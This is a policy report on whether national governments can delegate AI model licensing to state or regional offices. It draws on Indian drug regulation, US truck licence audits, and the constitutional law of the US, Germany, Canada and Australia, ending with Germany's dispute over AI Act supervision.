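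| Chance that a dangerous applicant gets a licence | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Sixteen applications | 56% | 19% | 5% |
| Sixteen applications, each with a second review | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| No new attempt after a refusal | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When reviewers make the same mistakes, applicants gain less by trying many offices, but the second review is also less useful. In the last column, the central reviewers repeat every mistake the offices make, so they catch none of them. Central reviewers should therefore use some tests of their own.

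Applicants may also learn from each refusal. A developer that finds out which questions one office asks could train its model to pass them without removing the underlying danger. Its later attempts would then have better odds than its first, and 56 percent would be too low. (Other developers will fix the problem, which is what the regulator wants, so a refusal shouldn't bar a genuinely improved model forever.)

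Real offices also differ in strictness, as the studies of banking and workplace safety found. Suppose fifteen offices wrongly approve 1 percent of dangerous applicants and the sixteenth approves 40 percent. The average error rate is 3.4 percent, which might look fine in a national report. But a dangerous applicant who knows which office is weak goes there first and succeeds 40 percent of the time. A record of refusals hardly helps, because the applicant has no earlier refusals. A second review with a 5 percent error rate would cut the applicant's chance of approval to 2 percent.

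### Indian medicines, licensed by one state and sold in all of them

In India, state authorities license and inspect medicine factories under national rules, according to a government reply to the Indian Parliament. The central regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), controls the manufacture of a new drug for its first four years on the market. After that, any state can license other companies to make the drug for sale across the country.

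The Pulitzer Center's *The Massive Failures of India's Drug Regulatory System* (2025) reports that companies can choose a state for its regulation, taxes and incentives, and that a firm refused by one state can move to another. The firm may not have to move, because it can hire a manufacturer in the other state, according to Murali Neelakantan, a former general counsel of the drug maker Cipla.

Enforcement also varies between states. A 2019 study cited by the Pulitzer Center found that Telangana had caught 3,853 firms violating their licences and prosecuted none, while the small state of Mizoram had caught 141 and brought four prosecutions.

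A state can do little about a bad factory in another state. In *Petition on new drugs law*, Thakur (2021) gave the example of an inspector in Maharashtra who finds a substandard medicine from Himachal Pradesh. The inspector can file a criminal complaint, but can't raid the factory, cancel its licence or stop its products from entering Maharashtra. Thakur, who exposed violations at the drug maker Ranbaxy, blamed a "race to the bottom" among states competing for investment. In January 2020, 12 children in Jammu died after allegedly drinking adulterated syrup from a company in Himachal Pradesh. Regulators in various states had reportedly found the company's medicines substandard 19 times before.

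In 2022, syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company licensed in the state of Haryana, killed more than 70 children in The Gambia. Other Indian syrups killed children in Uzbekistan and Cameroon. The Pulitzer Center puts the total for the three countries at more than 100, while Khaleej Times' *India bans over-the-counter cough syrup purchase, makes doctor's prescription mandatory* (2026) gives about 90. Haryana's drug controller was later investigated for allegedly taking a bribe from Maiden to help switch test samples. Both disputed the allegation, and Maiden denies responsibility for the deaths.

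The central government responded by requiring a government laboratory to test cough syrups before export, but it did not require this for syrups sold in India.

In 2025 Coldrif, a cough syrup made in Tamil Nadu, killed children in another Indian state, Madhya Pradesh. Medical Dialogues' *700 plus cough syrup makers under scrutiny after child deaths in MP* (2025) cites a minister who put the number at 26. The syrup contained 48 percent diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent that damages the kidneys. The limit is 0.1 percent. Its maker, Sresan Pharmaceutical, had held a licence since 2011. South First's *Leaking equipment and non pharma materials* reports that inspectors recorded 364 violations at the factory, but only after the deaths.

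In Outlook India's *CDSCO Investigation Exposes Regulatory Lapses In Coldrif Cough Syrup Case*, CDSCO sources blamed the state. They said Tamil Nadu's regulator had never told them about Sresan, which was missing from the central databases. They also said state officials audited the factory on 1 and 2 October without informing the CDSCO, stayed away from the CDSCO's inspection on 3 October and delayed sharing the laboratory result. The CDSCO advised the state on 4 October to cancel Sresan's licence, but the state had still not done so when police arrested the owner several days later.

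The central officials were unnamed and were criticising another agency during a scandal, so their account may be one-sided. But Tamil Nadu's response partly supports it. The state eventually cancelled the licence and suspended two senior inspectors for dereliction of duty, according to The Free Press Journal's *Tamil Nadu Cancels Sresan Pharma License*.

The central regulator had weaknesses too. It began building a national database in 2023 and sent reminders to manufacturers and to Tamil Nadu, but Sresan still wasn't in the database two years later. At the end of 2023, the regulator had filled only 201 of its 504 approved posts for drug inspectors.

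Neither Maiden nor Sresan is known to have tried another state first. The evidence for forum shopping in India comes mostly from lawyers and campaigners, who say it is possible and that companies do it. The evidence is much stronger that one office's failure can harm people far outside its territory.

It may also be hard to tell in advance which office is weak. In 2021, Thakur listed Tamil Nadu among the states with "very competent and experienced" inspectors.

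### What India has changed since

After the Coldrif deaths, the government made manufacturers test finished syrup for the solvent (Roy 2025, *WHO Alert Spurs India's Probe Into Deadly Cough Syrup*). By February 2026 the central regulator, the CDSCO, had inspected more than 90 percent of India's 1,100 cough syrup makers and found many lapses. Some licensed manufacturers had not been testing every batch of their ingredients. The CDSCO now requires digital clearance for each batch of high-risk solvents (Business Standard, *CDSCO mandates digital batch-wise clearance for high-risk pharma solvents*).

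Two proposals from November 2026 would go further. One would allow immediate suspension of a manufacturing licence after a critical quality failure, according to Webindia123's *Instant freeze on substandard drugs* (2026). The other would require manufacturers of antimicrobials, such as antibiotics and antivirals, to get central permission before applying to a state. Koul, in *Centre proposes central approval for antimicrobials amid AMR concerns*, notes that this requirement already covers seven kinds of specialised products, including vaccines and gene therapies. Antimicrobial licences that states have already granted would remain valid, according to Hindustan Times' *Antimicrobial makers may need Centre’s nod before seeking licences*, so the new check would not correct past mistakes.

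India still lacks a reliable shared record. In July 2026 an advisory committee recommended both a comprehensive database of approvals and public disclosure of states' enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences And Healthcare Newsletter* (2026).

Attempts to centralise all manufacturing licences have repeatedly stalled. An expert committee recommended the change in 2003, but Parliament never debated a 2013 bill to make it. Since 2017, central and state inspectors have had to inspect new factories together before a state issues a licence, though Thakur complained that nobody had explained what happens if they disagree. A 2023 draft bill again proposed that the CDSCO issue manufacturing licences, while the states kept licensing sales. According to The Indian Express' *‘Suggestions not accepted’* (2026), ministries were considering a bill in August 2026 that industry groups oppose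 and describe as nearly the same as the 2023 draft.

Centralising would also be expensive. OrissaPOST's *Centre should regulate manufacturing of drugs instead of state bodies* (2023) reports that almost every district has a state drug control office, and that an official said the CDSCO would need more staff and infrastructure to take over. Kadam, Maigetter and colleagues note that national committees have reported shortages of drug inspectors since 1975. Thakur proposed moving the state inspectors into the national agency, which would keep their experience but would not increase the number of inspectors.

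### American truck licences and the federal audits

American states follow federal standards when they issue the commercial licences needed to drive large trucks, and a driver licensed in one state can drive in all of them. Drivers normally apply in their home state, so they have much less choice of office than Indian drug makers do. The main lesson of this case is how well a national government can correct a state whose licences are valid everywhere.

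The dispute is about "non-domiciled" licences, which states issue to certain foreign nationals living in the United States. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) began reviewing New York's programme in July 2025. The next month, a truck driver with a California licence made an illegal U-turn in Florida, causing a crash that killed three people. Florida officials said the driver had entered the country illegally, according to Newsmax's *Federal Audit Puts Ill. CDL Program Under Scrutiny* (2026).

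The auditors concluded that New York had improperly issued 107 of 200 sampled licences and permits, or 53 percent, according to FreightWaves' *DOT cuts funding to NY, cites non-domiciled CDL policies*. In Illinois the figure was 29 of 150, or 19 percent. By May 2026, federal officials said they had found improper licences in more than 30 states, acted against 26 and prompted the revocation of more than 28,000 licences.

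The FMCSA told Illinois to stop issuing the licences and threatened to withhold up to $64.3 million in highway money in fiscal 2027 and up to $128.6 million in each following year. The agency could also decertify the state's whole commercial licensing programme. In April 2026 it decided to withhold $73.5 million from New York, about 4 percent of the state's money under two federal highway programmes.

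Many states complied. Land Line's *New York dealt funding hit over non-domiciled CDLs* reports that by April nine of them, including Texas, Utah, Minnesota and New Jersey, had made corrections and received permission to resume issuing the licenses.

New York refused. State officials said they had followed the federal rules and that audits during the first Trump administration had supported this, according to Truck News' *FMCSA withholds $73 million from N.Y. over non-domiciled CDLs*. The governor's spokesman called the charges an attack on Democratic states. However, the FMCSA's list of 23 states under review included nine with Republican governors, so the audits weren't limited to Democratic states.

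The main dispute was over expiry dates. FreightWaves' opinion column *New York to lose $73 million playing licensing games with the Duffy*, which sided with the auditors, reported that New York's computers issued eight-year licences by default, even when a driver's work permit ended much sooner. New York replied that no federal rule required the two dates to match.

*Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers* (Rahman, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court agreed with New York on 13 November 2026. The rules at the time required drivers to have valid immigration documents when they applied, but did not require the licence to expire when those documents did, so the FMCSA could not withhold money on that ground.

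This makes the 53 percent figure very doubtful. In 101 of the 200 sampled cases, the agency objected that the licence outlasted the driver's documents. If those cases were among the 107 and had no other fault, the share of improper licences would fall to 3 percent. Some of the Illinois violations were the same kind, so the 19 percent figure may also be too high. Neither figure measures how many unsafe drivers had licences, because the reported violations concerned immigration papers, not driving ability.

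The FMCSA has now written the requirement into its rules. Since March 2026, a non-domiciled licence has generally lasted no longer than a year or the driver's authorised stay, whichever ends first. The new rule also limits eligibility to three visa categories, and Land Line reports that it should take nearly 200,000 licence holders off the road. A separate legal challenge to the rule is pending. The expiry limit leaves states much less to interpret, which should make future audits easier to defend. An AI regulator would likewise need to write down its tests before auditing the offices that apply them.

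### The remedies and their price

**Assigning the office.** A national body could assign each application to an office at random instead of letting the applicant choose. In the example with one very weak office, this would cut a dangerous applicant's chance of approval on the first attempt from 40 percent to 3.4 percent, the average across all offices. The system would still need a record of refusals, or the applicant could keep applying until it was assigned to the weak office. Every office would also have to be able to handle any case, including those of distant applicants. For factories this would mean a lot of travel, but officials can test a model served online from anywhere, so random assignment would suit AI fairly well. With only about 40 frontier applications a year, though, a country would want a few expert offices rather than one in every state.

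**Home-office rules.** The applicant's location can also determine which office issues the licence. This works reasonably well for truck drivers, since most people won't move house to get a licence. Companies are more mobile, and under the GDPR's lead-authority system they can influence who supervises them by choosing where to put their European headquarters. An AI developer could probably move its legal headquarters more easily than a drug maker could move a factory. The rule stops a developer from trying sixteen offices in turn, but a weak or protective home office can still license that developer for the whole country. The rule works better for hospitals and other organisations that use AI at a fixed address.

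**Licences valid only locally.** If each licence covers only the issuing office's territory, a weak office mainly endangers its own residents. But a safe company needs sixteen approvals to operate nationally. If each office wrongly refuses safe applicants 5 percent of the time, that company has a 44 percent chance of getting all sixteen on its first try. Local licences also work only if the product stays inside the territory. A state could enforce this for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but users of an online model can disguise their location, and nobody can confine a model whose developer has published it for download.

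**Central approval.** A second review by a central body doesn't depend on where the developer or its users are, so it can work for an online model. But it takes time and expert staff, and it makes wrongful refusals more common. If each stage wrongly refuses 5 percent of safe applicants, nearly 10 percent will fail at one stage or the other. State officials may also become less careful if they expect the central reviewers to catch their mistakes. And if the central body has to repeat the whole assessment of a frontier model, the state review adds little except delay.

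A shared record of refusals takes less work than a second review, but it is only useful if every office keeps it up to date. Sresan was missing from India's central databases, which shows how easily such a record can have gaps. For AI, the record would also have to identify the model and the people behind the application. Otherwise a developer could retrain the model slightly, rename it and apply through a subsidiary. A complete ban on reapplying would make one office's wrongful refusal permanent, so applicants would need a way to appeal. Sending a revised model back to the office that refused it, along with the earlier findings, would be fairer than a ban.

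A central power to suspend licences would work better for online models than for medicines. After the Coldrif deaths, officials had to recall bottles across several states. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Developers can't do this with models published for download, so any central check on those has to come before release.

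## Can a national government lawfully delegate licensing and take it back?

A national government needs legal authority over the delegated offices before it can review their decisions or suspend their licences, and federal constitutions limit that authority in different ways. The United States forbids the national government from giving states some orders that are routine in Germany. Canada lets each province choose whether to run federal gun licensing, and Australia's High Court undermined a national scheme that every state had agreed to.

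### American states can refuse

The US Congress may not order a state to run a federal licensing system, even a small or temporary one. Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering rule. The Supreme Court applied it in 1992 in *New York v. United States*. Congress had required each state either to arrange for disposal of the low-level radioactive waste from its hospitals, laboratories and power plants or to take ownership of it. The Court struck down this requirement because Congress had no power to command either option. It upheld milder parts of the law, which paid states that met their deadlines and let states with disposal sites charge other states more and eventually refuse their waste.

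Five years later, in *Printz v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to individual officials. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a "reasonable effort" to check handgun buyers' backgrounds within five business days. The duty would end once a national computer system was ready, by November 1998. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, challenged it and won 5–4.

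The government argued that the sheriffs made no policy and that the burden on them was light. The Court replied that even deciding how many hours to spend on a background check involves policy, and it refused to weigh the law's benefits against the burden. States would have a stronger case against a federal order to license AI models, since judging whether a model is safe takes far more discretion than looking up a criminal record.

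The Court reasoned in part that members of Congress could take credit for solving a problem while the states paid for the solution. State officials would also take the blame for federal mistakes, since a buyer refused because of an error in a federal database would probably complain to the sheriff. The majority also objected that the Act left enforcement to thousands of officers whom the President could neither appoint nor dismiss. It conceded that the President also loses some control when states volunteer, so an AI scheme that lawfully relied on volunteering states would still have this weakness.

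Justice O'Connor noted in a separate opinion in *Printz* that the Court had not decided whether Congress may require state agencies simply to report information, as it does with missing children. It is therefore uncertain whether Congress could make state agencies send AI incident reports to a national register.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, the Court added that Congress may not forbid a state legislature from passing a law. Federal law can still override state law, but only by regulating private parties. The proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws would have to meet that test.

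### What Congress may offer instead

Congress can get much of what it wants by offering states incentives. Caminker concludes in an encyclopedia entry on *New York v. United States* that Congress keeps ample authority to encourage states but has only limited authority to coerce them.

One kind of offer is conditional preemption. Congress regulates an activity directly and bars states from regulating it unless their programmes meet federal standards. If a state declines, a federal agency regulates the activity there. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for surface mining in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) because a state could leave the whole burden of regulation to the federal government. Tennessee gave up its own programme in 1984, and federal officials took over. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers states a similar choice through its agreements with them.

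A state has little reason to help run federal licensing unless it would lose power by refusing. *Federalism & Algorithms* (Rubenstein) points out that the absence of federal law cannot displace state law, so Congress would have to create a federal AI licence before it could offer states a share in running it. Congress's leverage would also depend on the law's scope. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) notes that courts have read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state rules on building and running nuclear plants, and state laws motivated by radiation risks, but leaving many other state laws on nuclear plants in force. If a federal AI law displaced only state rules on frontier models, a state without such rules would lose very little by declining.

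Congress can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let it withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must be unambiguous, related to the purpose of the money, and not so coercive that states have no real choice but to accept. Congress violated the last requirement in 2010, when it threatened to withhold all funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, from states that did not expand the programme. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice Roberts compared the threat to a gun to the head, noting that a state could lose more than 10 percent of its whole budget.

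The Supreme Court has never said at what percentage, between those in *Dole* and *NFIB*, a funding cut becomes coercive. The 4 percent cut in New York's highway money over truck licences looks much more like *Dole* than *NFIB*, though the state won its case on other grounds.

Congress has no obvious large existing grant to use for AI. It would probably have to offer new money to pay for state reviewers, and a state could turn that down.

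### A federal agency needs permission to delegate

If Congress has given a decision to a federal agency, the agency needs more than willing states to delegate it lawfully. A federal appeals court explained why in *U.S. Telecom v. FCC* (2004). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks the big telephone companies had to lease to competitors. The FCC passed some of these decisions to state utility commissions, arguing that the law did not forbid it.

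The court rejected that argument. It presumed that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff, but it required positive evidence that Congress meant to allow delegation to anyone outside the agency, including a state. An agency remains responsible for its staff and can correct them. When a state commission decides instead, the public can't easily tell whom to hold responsible, and the commission may not share the agency's national outlook.

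The court did allow states to gather facts and give advice, as long as the federal agency makes the final decision itself. An agency may also require another body's approval as a reasonable condition of granting its own. Without special permission from Congress, a national AI regulator could therefore ask a state laboratory to test a model, but it couldn't let the state issue the licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can hand over licensing to states because section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows it.

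The statute should also let the federal government take the work back. Federal officials can then do it with their own staff, but they can't order the state's employees to continue under federal management.

### German states have to carry out federal law

Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Printz*, Justice Breyer pointed out that other federations, and the European Union, rely on member governments to carry out central laws. The majority thought this irrelevant to interpreting the American constitution, but it is relevant to a country designing a new regime. Germany is the best example of this arrangement.

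Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the country's sixteen states (Länder) to carry out most federal laws. It provides for two versions of this arrangement and sets out the federal government's powers under each (English text published by Legislationline).

Normally a Land executes federal law "in its own right". It sets up the offices, and federal supervisors can object that a decision broke the law but not that it was unwise. If the Land won't correct a fault, the federal government can take the matter to the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the Länder governments sit, and the losing side can then go to the Constitutional Court. The federal government can give orders in individual cases only if a federal law passed with the Bundesrat's consent allows it.

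If a federal law prescribes how offices should handle applications, a Land may also generally adopt a different procedure. The federal parliament can rule this out only in exceptional cases where there is a special need for uniformity, and only with the Bundesrat's consent. But with the same consent, the federal government can issue general administrative provisions, so a common manual for assessing AI systems would be possible.

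In some fields, including nuclear energy, the Länder instead act "on federal commission". The offices still belong to the Land, but a federal ministry can give them binding instructions, demand their files and object to decisions it considers unwise. The Länder license nuclear plants, but according to the federal environment ministry (BMUV) in *Constitution and Laws*, the federal government can take over the technical judgement when it thinks this necessary.

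### What the Kalkar ruling allows

The leading case on these instructions concerned an unfinished reactor at Kalkar in the Land of North Rhine-Westphalia. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Land's technology minister ordered a reassessment of the safety plans, according to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*. The federal environment minister ordered the project to continue based on the earlier findings. The Land sued and lost in May 1990.

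The Constitutional Court distinguished between judging an application and dealing with the applicant. The Land does both at first. The federal government can take over the judgement at any time, but the Land always keeps the right to deal with the applicant and issue the decision. A federal minister can therefore decide that a reactor is safe and require a Land official who disagrees to sign the licence.

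The Land has few defences against a federal instruction. The instruction must be clear and the Land must have a chance to comment first, according to *X. AG-Fall (Staatsorganisationsrecht)*, a teaching case from Ruhr-Universität Bochum. But a Land can't have an instruction annulled just because its content is wrong. According to Durner's *Staatsrecht I*, the instruction violates the Land's rights only if the federal government had no right to give one. In a similar teaching case, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin infers that this probably holds even for an instruction that breaks the Nuclear Energy Act. The Court allowed an exception for an instruction so dangerous that nobody could responsibly carry it out.

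This is a powerful tool for consistency, since one ministry could impose the same judgement on all sixteen Länder. It also creates the confusion about who is to blame that worried the American judges. It didn't get the reactor running, and the federal government abandoned the project in March 1991, ten months after its victory, following years of rising costs and resistance from the Land.

A later dispute, over the Biblis A reactor in Hessen, shows how political such instructions can become. Gille (2002) recounts in *The Kernkraftwerk Biblis-A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* that Hessen's government, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, drafted several orders between 1994 and 1997 to close the reactor temporarily. A conservative-led federal government blocked each one. By late 1999, Hessen had a conservative-led government that was approving changes at the plant, and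 a federal government of Social Democrats and Greens instructed it to approve nothing more without federal consent. The reactor's operator faced opposite federal policies within two years, although the basic division of powers hadn't changed.

The federal government then negotiated with the operator without involving Hessen. The Constitutional Court allowed this in 2002 because the talks produced nothing legally binding. But it confirmed that the federal government may not issue the decision in the Land's place. Two dissenting judges thought the talks had gone too far and that the public could no longer tell which government was responsible.

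If a Land disobeys, the federal government can use "federal coercion". This requires the Bundesrat's consent and lets the federal government instruct every Land and its authorities, according to the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. No federal government has used this power since the Basic Law took effect in 1949.

### Moving a German task to the centre

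The Basic Law does not provide for federal commission in AI, so giving a federal ministry Kalkar-style powers over AI licences would probably need a constitutional amendment, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. A federal law could allow federal instructions in individual cases if the Bundesrat agreed.

A simpler option is to give the whole task to a federal agency. Parliament can do this by ordinary law in any field where it has power to legislate, but the agency must be able to handle the work for the whole country centrally, without branch offices and with no more than occasional help from Länder authorities. Branch offices require an urgent need, the Bundesrat's consent and a majority of all members of parliament. *Bundesausbildungsförderung als Gegenstand bundeseigener Verwaltung* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024) examined whether student grants could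 be handled centrally and found no obvious obstacle, because officials decide on applications in writing or electronically.

Licensing general-purpose models looks similar, since a central office can test a model without visiting anyone. Inspecting how thousands of hospitals and employers use AI would be much harder to fit under the rule. (How far the constitution lets the federal government centralise is also part of the dispute over Germany's own AI law.)

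### Canada lets provinces choose, with a federal substitute

Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures may not delegate their lawmaking powers to each other. The constitution gives each of them its own subjects, and they can't change that division by agreement. In 1952, in a case about marketing potatoes from Prince Edward Island, the Court accepted that Parliament may give administrative powers to a board that a province has created.

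In Canada, licensing trucking companies that cross provincial borders is a federal matter, but Parliament let provincial boards do it and told them to treat these companies as they treated local ones. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Coughlin* (1968), although it meant that each province's own rules, including future changes to them, decided who got a licence under a federal law. A delegation can therefore be constitutional even if all ten provinces apply different standards.

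Parliament kept more control over guns. The Firearms Act of 1995 sets national criteria for a licence to own a gun, which is valid across the country. A chief firearms officer in each province decides on applications. The provincial government may appoint this officer, and if it doesn't, the federal government does. Alberta and Saskatchewan declined to take part at first, but applicants there always had an office to go to because federally appointed officers handled licences until both provinces appointed their own in 2021.

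Under the Act, provincial officers handle licensing, but a federal registrar registers the types of gun that still require registration. This division suits the two jobs fairly well, because judging whether a person is dangerous may require local inquiries, while a register is most useful when it is in one place.

Alberta challenged Canada's *Firearms Act* as an intrusion on the provinces' power over property. In a 2000 reference, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld both licensing and registration as criminal law, a federal subject, because their purpose was public safety. The chief firearms officers' discretion to refuse a licence didn't turn the Act into ordinary economic regulation, partly because the Act itself defined the offences instead of leaving that to officials.

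A federal AI licence might be harder to defend in court in Canada. In 2010 a closely divided Supreme Court struck down much of a federal law that controlled and licensed fertility treatment, because it found that those parts regulated medical practice, a provincial matter. Parliament would have a stronger case for licensing models that could help someone build a weapon than for licensing every AI tool in a clinic.

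The federal government can appoint an officer where a province has none, but the Act gives it no general power to dismiss a provincial appointee who is doing the job badly. Parliament would have to change the law to give it that power. Refused applicants can go to a provincial court judge, but this doesn't protect the public from an officer who is too lenient.

Parliament can also end a shared system without the provinces' agreement. In 2012 it abolished the registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns and ordered the records destroyed. Quebec, whose officials had helped run the system, wanted its share of the data for its own register, but the Supreme Court ruled against it five to four in 2015. The law creating a national AI register should therefore give any province that helps build it a right to copies of the records.

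### Australia's agreement was not enough

Australia's difficulties arose from delegation in the other direction, from the states to national bodies. In 1990 the High Court held that the national government, the Commonwealth, had no power to make laws on forming companies. The governments then agreed on an arrangement that looked to businesses like one national system. Each state adopted the same company law as its own and gave the work of applying it to a Commonwealth regulator, Commonwealth prosecutors and the federal courts.

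*Re Wakim* (1999) removed the federal courts from this arrangement. The constitution lists the kinds of case that federal courts may hear, and the High Court held that states can't add to the list, even if the Commonwealth consents. Disputes under the state company laws had to go back to state courts, and the states passed emergency laws to preserve the effect of earlier federal judgments.

A year later, *R v Hughes* cast doubt on the authority of the regulator and the prosecutors. A man accused of an offence under Western Australia's company law argued that a Commonwealth prosecutor had no authority to bring the case. The High Court let the prosecution continue, but only because the investments were in the United States and the Commonwealth has power over foreign trade and external affairs. The Court reasoned that if a state law imposes a duty on a Commonwealth officer, the Commonwealth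 needs a constitutional power of its own to support that duty. A purely local company case might have had no such support. Nobody could be sure which decisions were valid, which was probably more damaging than a clear defeat would have been.

The states solved the problem for companies by referring their power to the Commonwealth, which the constitution allows. The Corporations Act of 2001 is therefore ordinary federal law, which a federal regulator and federal courts can apply everywhere. To protect themselves, the states limited the referrals to five years at first, and they have had to renew them since.

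Other schemes adapted by avoiding Commonwealth officers. Since 2010, doctors and nurses have registered once to practise anywhere in Australia. This registration works as a licence because they may not practise without it. The agency that supports the registration boards operates nationally, but it isn't a Commonwealth body and gets its powers from matching state and territory laws. The drawback is that important changes need agreement among the governments, and a state can keep part of the work, as New South Wales does with complaints.

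The Commonwealth could probably license most AI developers without the states' help, because most are companies and the High Court interpreted the Commonwealth's power over companies broadly in 2006. State agencies and individuals who develop AI would be harder to reach, but the states could cover them by passing matching laws or referring power to the Commonwealth.

### What the centre can do in each country

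Canada's gun law is the most useful model for an AI licence, because a province can refuse to take part without leaving a gap in licensing. Germany's federal commission gives the national government the most control over individual decisions, but not the right to replace an office that is slow to act. The table applies only if the national government has power over the subject.

| System | Compel states to do the work? | Instruct their officials? | Override a decision? | Replace the office? |
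|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, but it can offer money or a choice | Only on terms the state has accepted | If Congress has provided for it | Yes, with federal staff, if Congress has provided for it |
| Germany, in the Länder's own right | Yes | Only if a law with Bundesrat consent allows it | Not directly; legal disputes go to the Bundesrat and the Constitutional Court | Only by a law moving a suitable task to a central agency |
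| Germany, on federal commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, by instructing the Land to change it | Not in individual cases |
| Canada, gun licensing | The Act doesn't try to | Mainly through the Act and its regulations | No general power; refused applicants can go to a judge | Yes, where the province has appointed nobody |
| Australia | Doubtful without state consent | As the shared scheme provides | As the shared scheme or a valid federal law provides | Yes, under its own powers or powers the states have referred |

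## What does delegation cost, and why did Germany's states object?

Germany's sixteen states asked the federal government or the EU to supervise AI, even though the constitution leaves the states to carry out most federal and EU law. They argued that each state would otherwise have to hire specialists who are hard to find, and that the states might reach different decisions.

The dispute was about the KI-MIG, the German law that implements the EU AI Act. The law mainly specifies which authorities supervise which AI systems and doesn't create a new licence. It took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities.

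### Who supervises which systems

The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy and other networks, is the default market surveillance authority. Its field includes AI for personnel management, critical infrastructure and education, according to PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*. The official text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes four main exceptions:

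- Authorities that already check products such as medical devices and toys also check the AI in them. Many of these are state agencies.
- The federal financial supervisor, BaFin, takes AI that is directly connected with a regulated financial activity, such as credit scoring.
- State media authorities take AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- Each state supervises the AI that its own public bodies offer or use, including its police, tax offices and town halls.

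The Network Agency also has an independent three-member chamber for sensitive uses such as policing, migration and the courts, but the chamber has no authority over state bodies. If the federal police and the Bavarian police bought the same high-risk software, the chamber would supervise the federal police's use of it, and a Bavarian authority would supervise the Bavarian police's use.

A coordination centre at the Network Agency is supposed to keep all these authorities consistent. It lends them experts on request, offers training and recommends ways to test systems. It also works towards common answers to legal questions that arise in several fields, and it may set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities. But the centre can only advise, so it can't settle a disagreement between two state authorities about the same software.

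### The states asked for less work

The Bundesrat, the states' chamber, adopted a resolution on 17 October 2025 asking for the AI Act to be enforced mainly at EU or federal level. In December the heads of the state governments and the federal chancellor agreed to pool complex administrative work and named the AI Act as suitable for this. The government's bill nevertheless left much of the work with the states.

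The Bundesrat's plenary responded on 27 March 2026, warning that many separate state authorities could interpret the Act differently and assess the same systems several times. It added that the states would commit extra money and staff in a field already short of specialists. The federal government published the Bundesrat's opinion together with a reply (Bundesregierung, 2026).

Tax software shows the problem. German states share the programming for their tax offices, so one state writes a program and all sixteen use it. Under the bill, up to sixteen authorities could assess the same program and disagree about it. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the tax office that developed the program should decide for all the states, as long as the others used it without relevant changes. The government said it would consider this, but the final law doesn't include it. The law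 also omits another Bundesrat proposal, which would have let states hand the supervision of their public bodies to the Network Agency by treaty.

But the states also wanted to keep a role, and asked for explicit power to run their own AI sandboxes, where companies can develop and test new systems under an authority's guidance. They apparently wanted the work that attracts companies more than they wanted the inspections. The government replied that the bill already allowed state sandboxes, but the states would have to pay for them.

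The federal parliament, the Bundestag, passed the bill on 11 June. The Bundesrat's committee on digital affairs then recommended mediation between the two chambers to revise it fundamentally. In the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), the committee again cited a shortage of specialists, the risk of diverging decisions, and duplicate structures. It wanted the government to examine every constitutional way of centralising the work.

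The committee wrote in the Bundesrat's name, but its text was only a recommendation, and the plenary didn't follow it. On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to request mediation, which let the law pass. Hamburg abstained on the motion, according to Senat Hamburg's *Abstimmverhalten des Landes Hamburg in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026). An abstention has the same effect as a no vote, because a motion needs a majority of all votes in the chamber.

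The plenary had itself made most of the committee's criticisms in March, so its July decision doesn't necessarily mean the states had changed their minds. They may have expected to get much of what they wanted another way. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, reports that the federal and state governments had reached an understanding to pool AI market surveillance at the Network Agency while keeping proven sector structures. The governments still had to conclude an administrative agreement, which the association wanted done straight after the summer break. Such an agreement could answer much of the states' objection, but it would have to overcome the constitutional doubts the government had raised in the spring.

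### Why the government kept the states involved

The federal government gave its main reasons in March, in its reply to the October resolution (Bundesregierung, 2026). Existing authorities know the products they oversee and the companies that make them. A company could keep dealing with the same authority, which would now check its AI as well. The government said many of the affected industries had asked for this.

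It also argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI component separately from the product that contains it. This argument is convincing for a toy or a medical device. If a central AI office checked the software in an insulin pump while a state office checked the pump, each might miss a danger that arises only when the two work together.

The argument doesn't apply to a state's own use of AI, since no existing product authority supervises a police force's face-recognition system. For such uses, the government relied on the constitution. It seriously doubted whether a federal agency could supervise state authorities, and it said the ban on "mixed administration" prevented the coordination centre from making binding decisions for them.

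The federal government and the states both said they wanted to avoid duplicate structures, but they meant different things. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger told parliament that the bill avoided such duplication, according to the Bundestag's *Zuspruch für Bundesnetzagentur als KI-Marktüberwachungsbehörde* (2026). The government was mainly concerned that a manufacturer would have to deal with two authorities for one product. The states were concerned that the federal government and sixteen states would all build up the same expertise. Both concerns were valid, and removing one kind of duplication tends to create the other.

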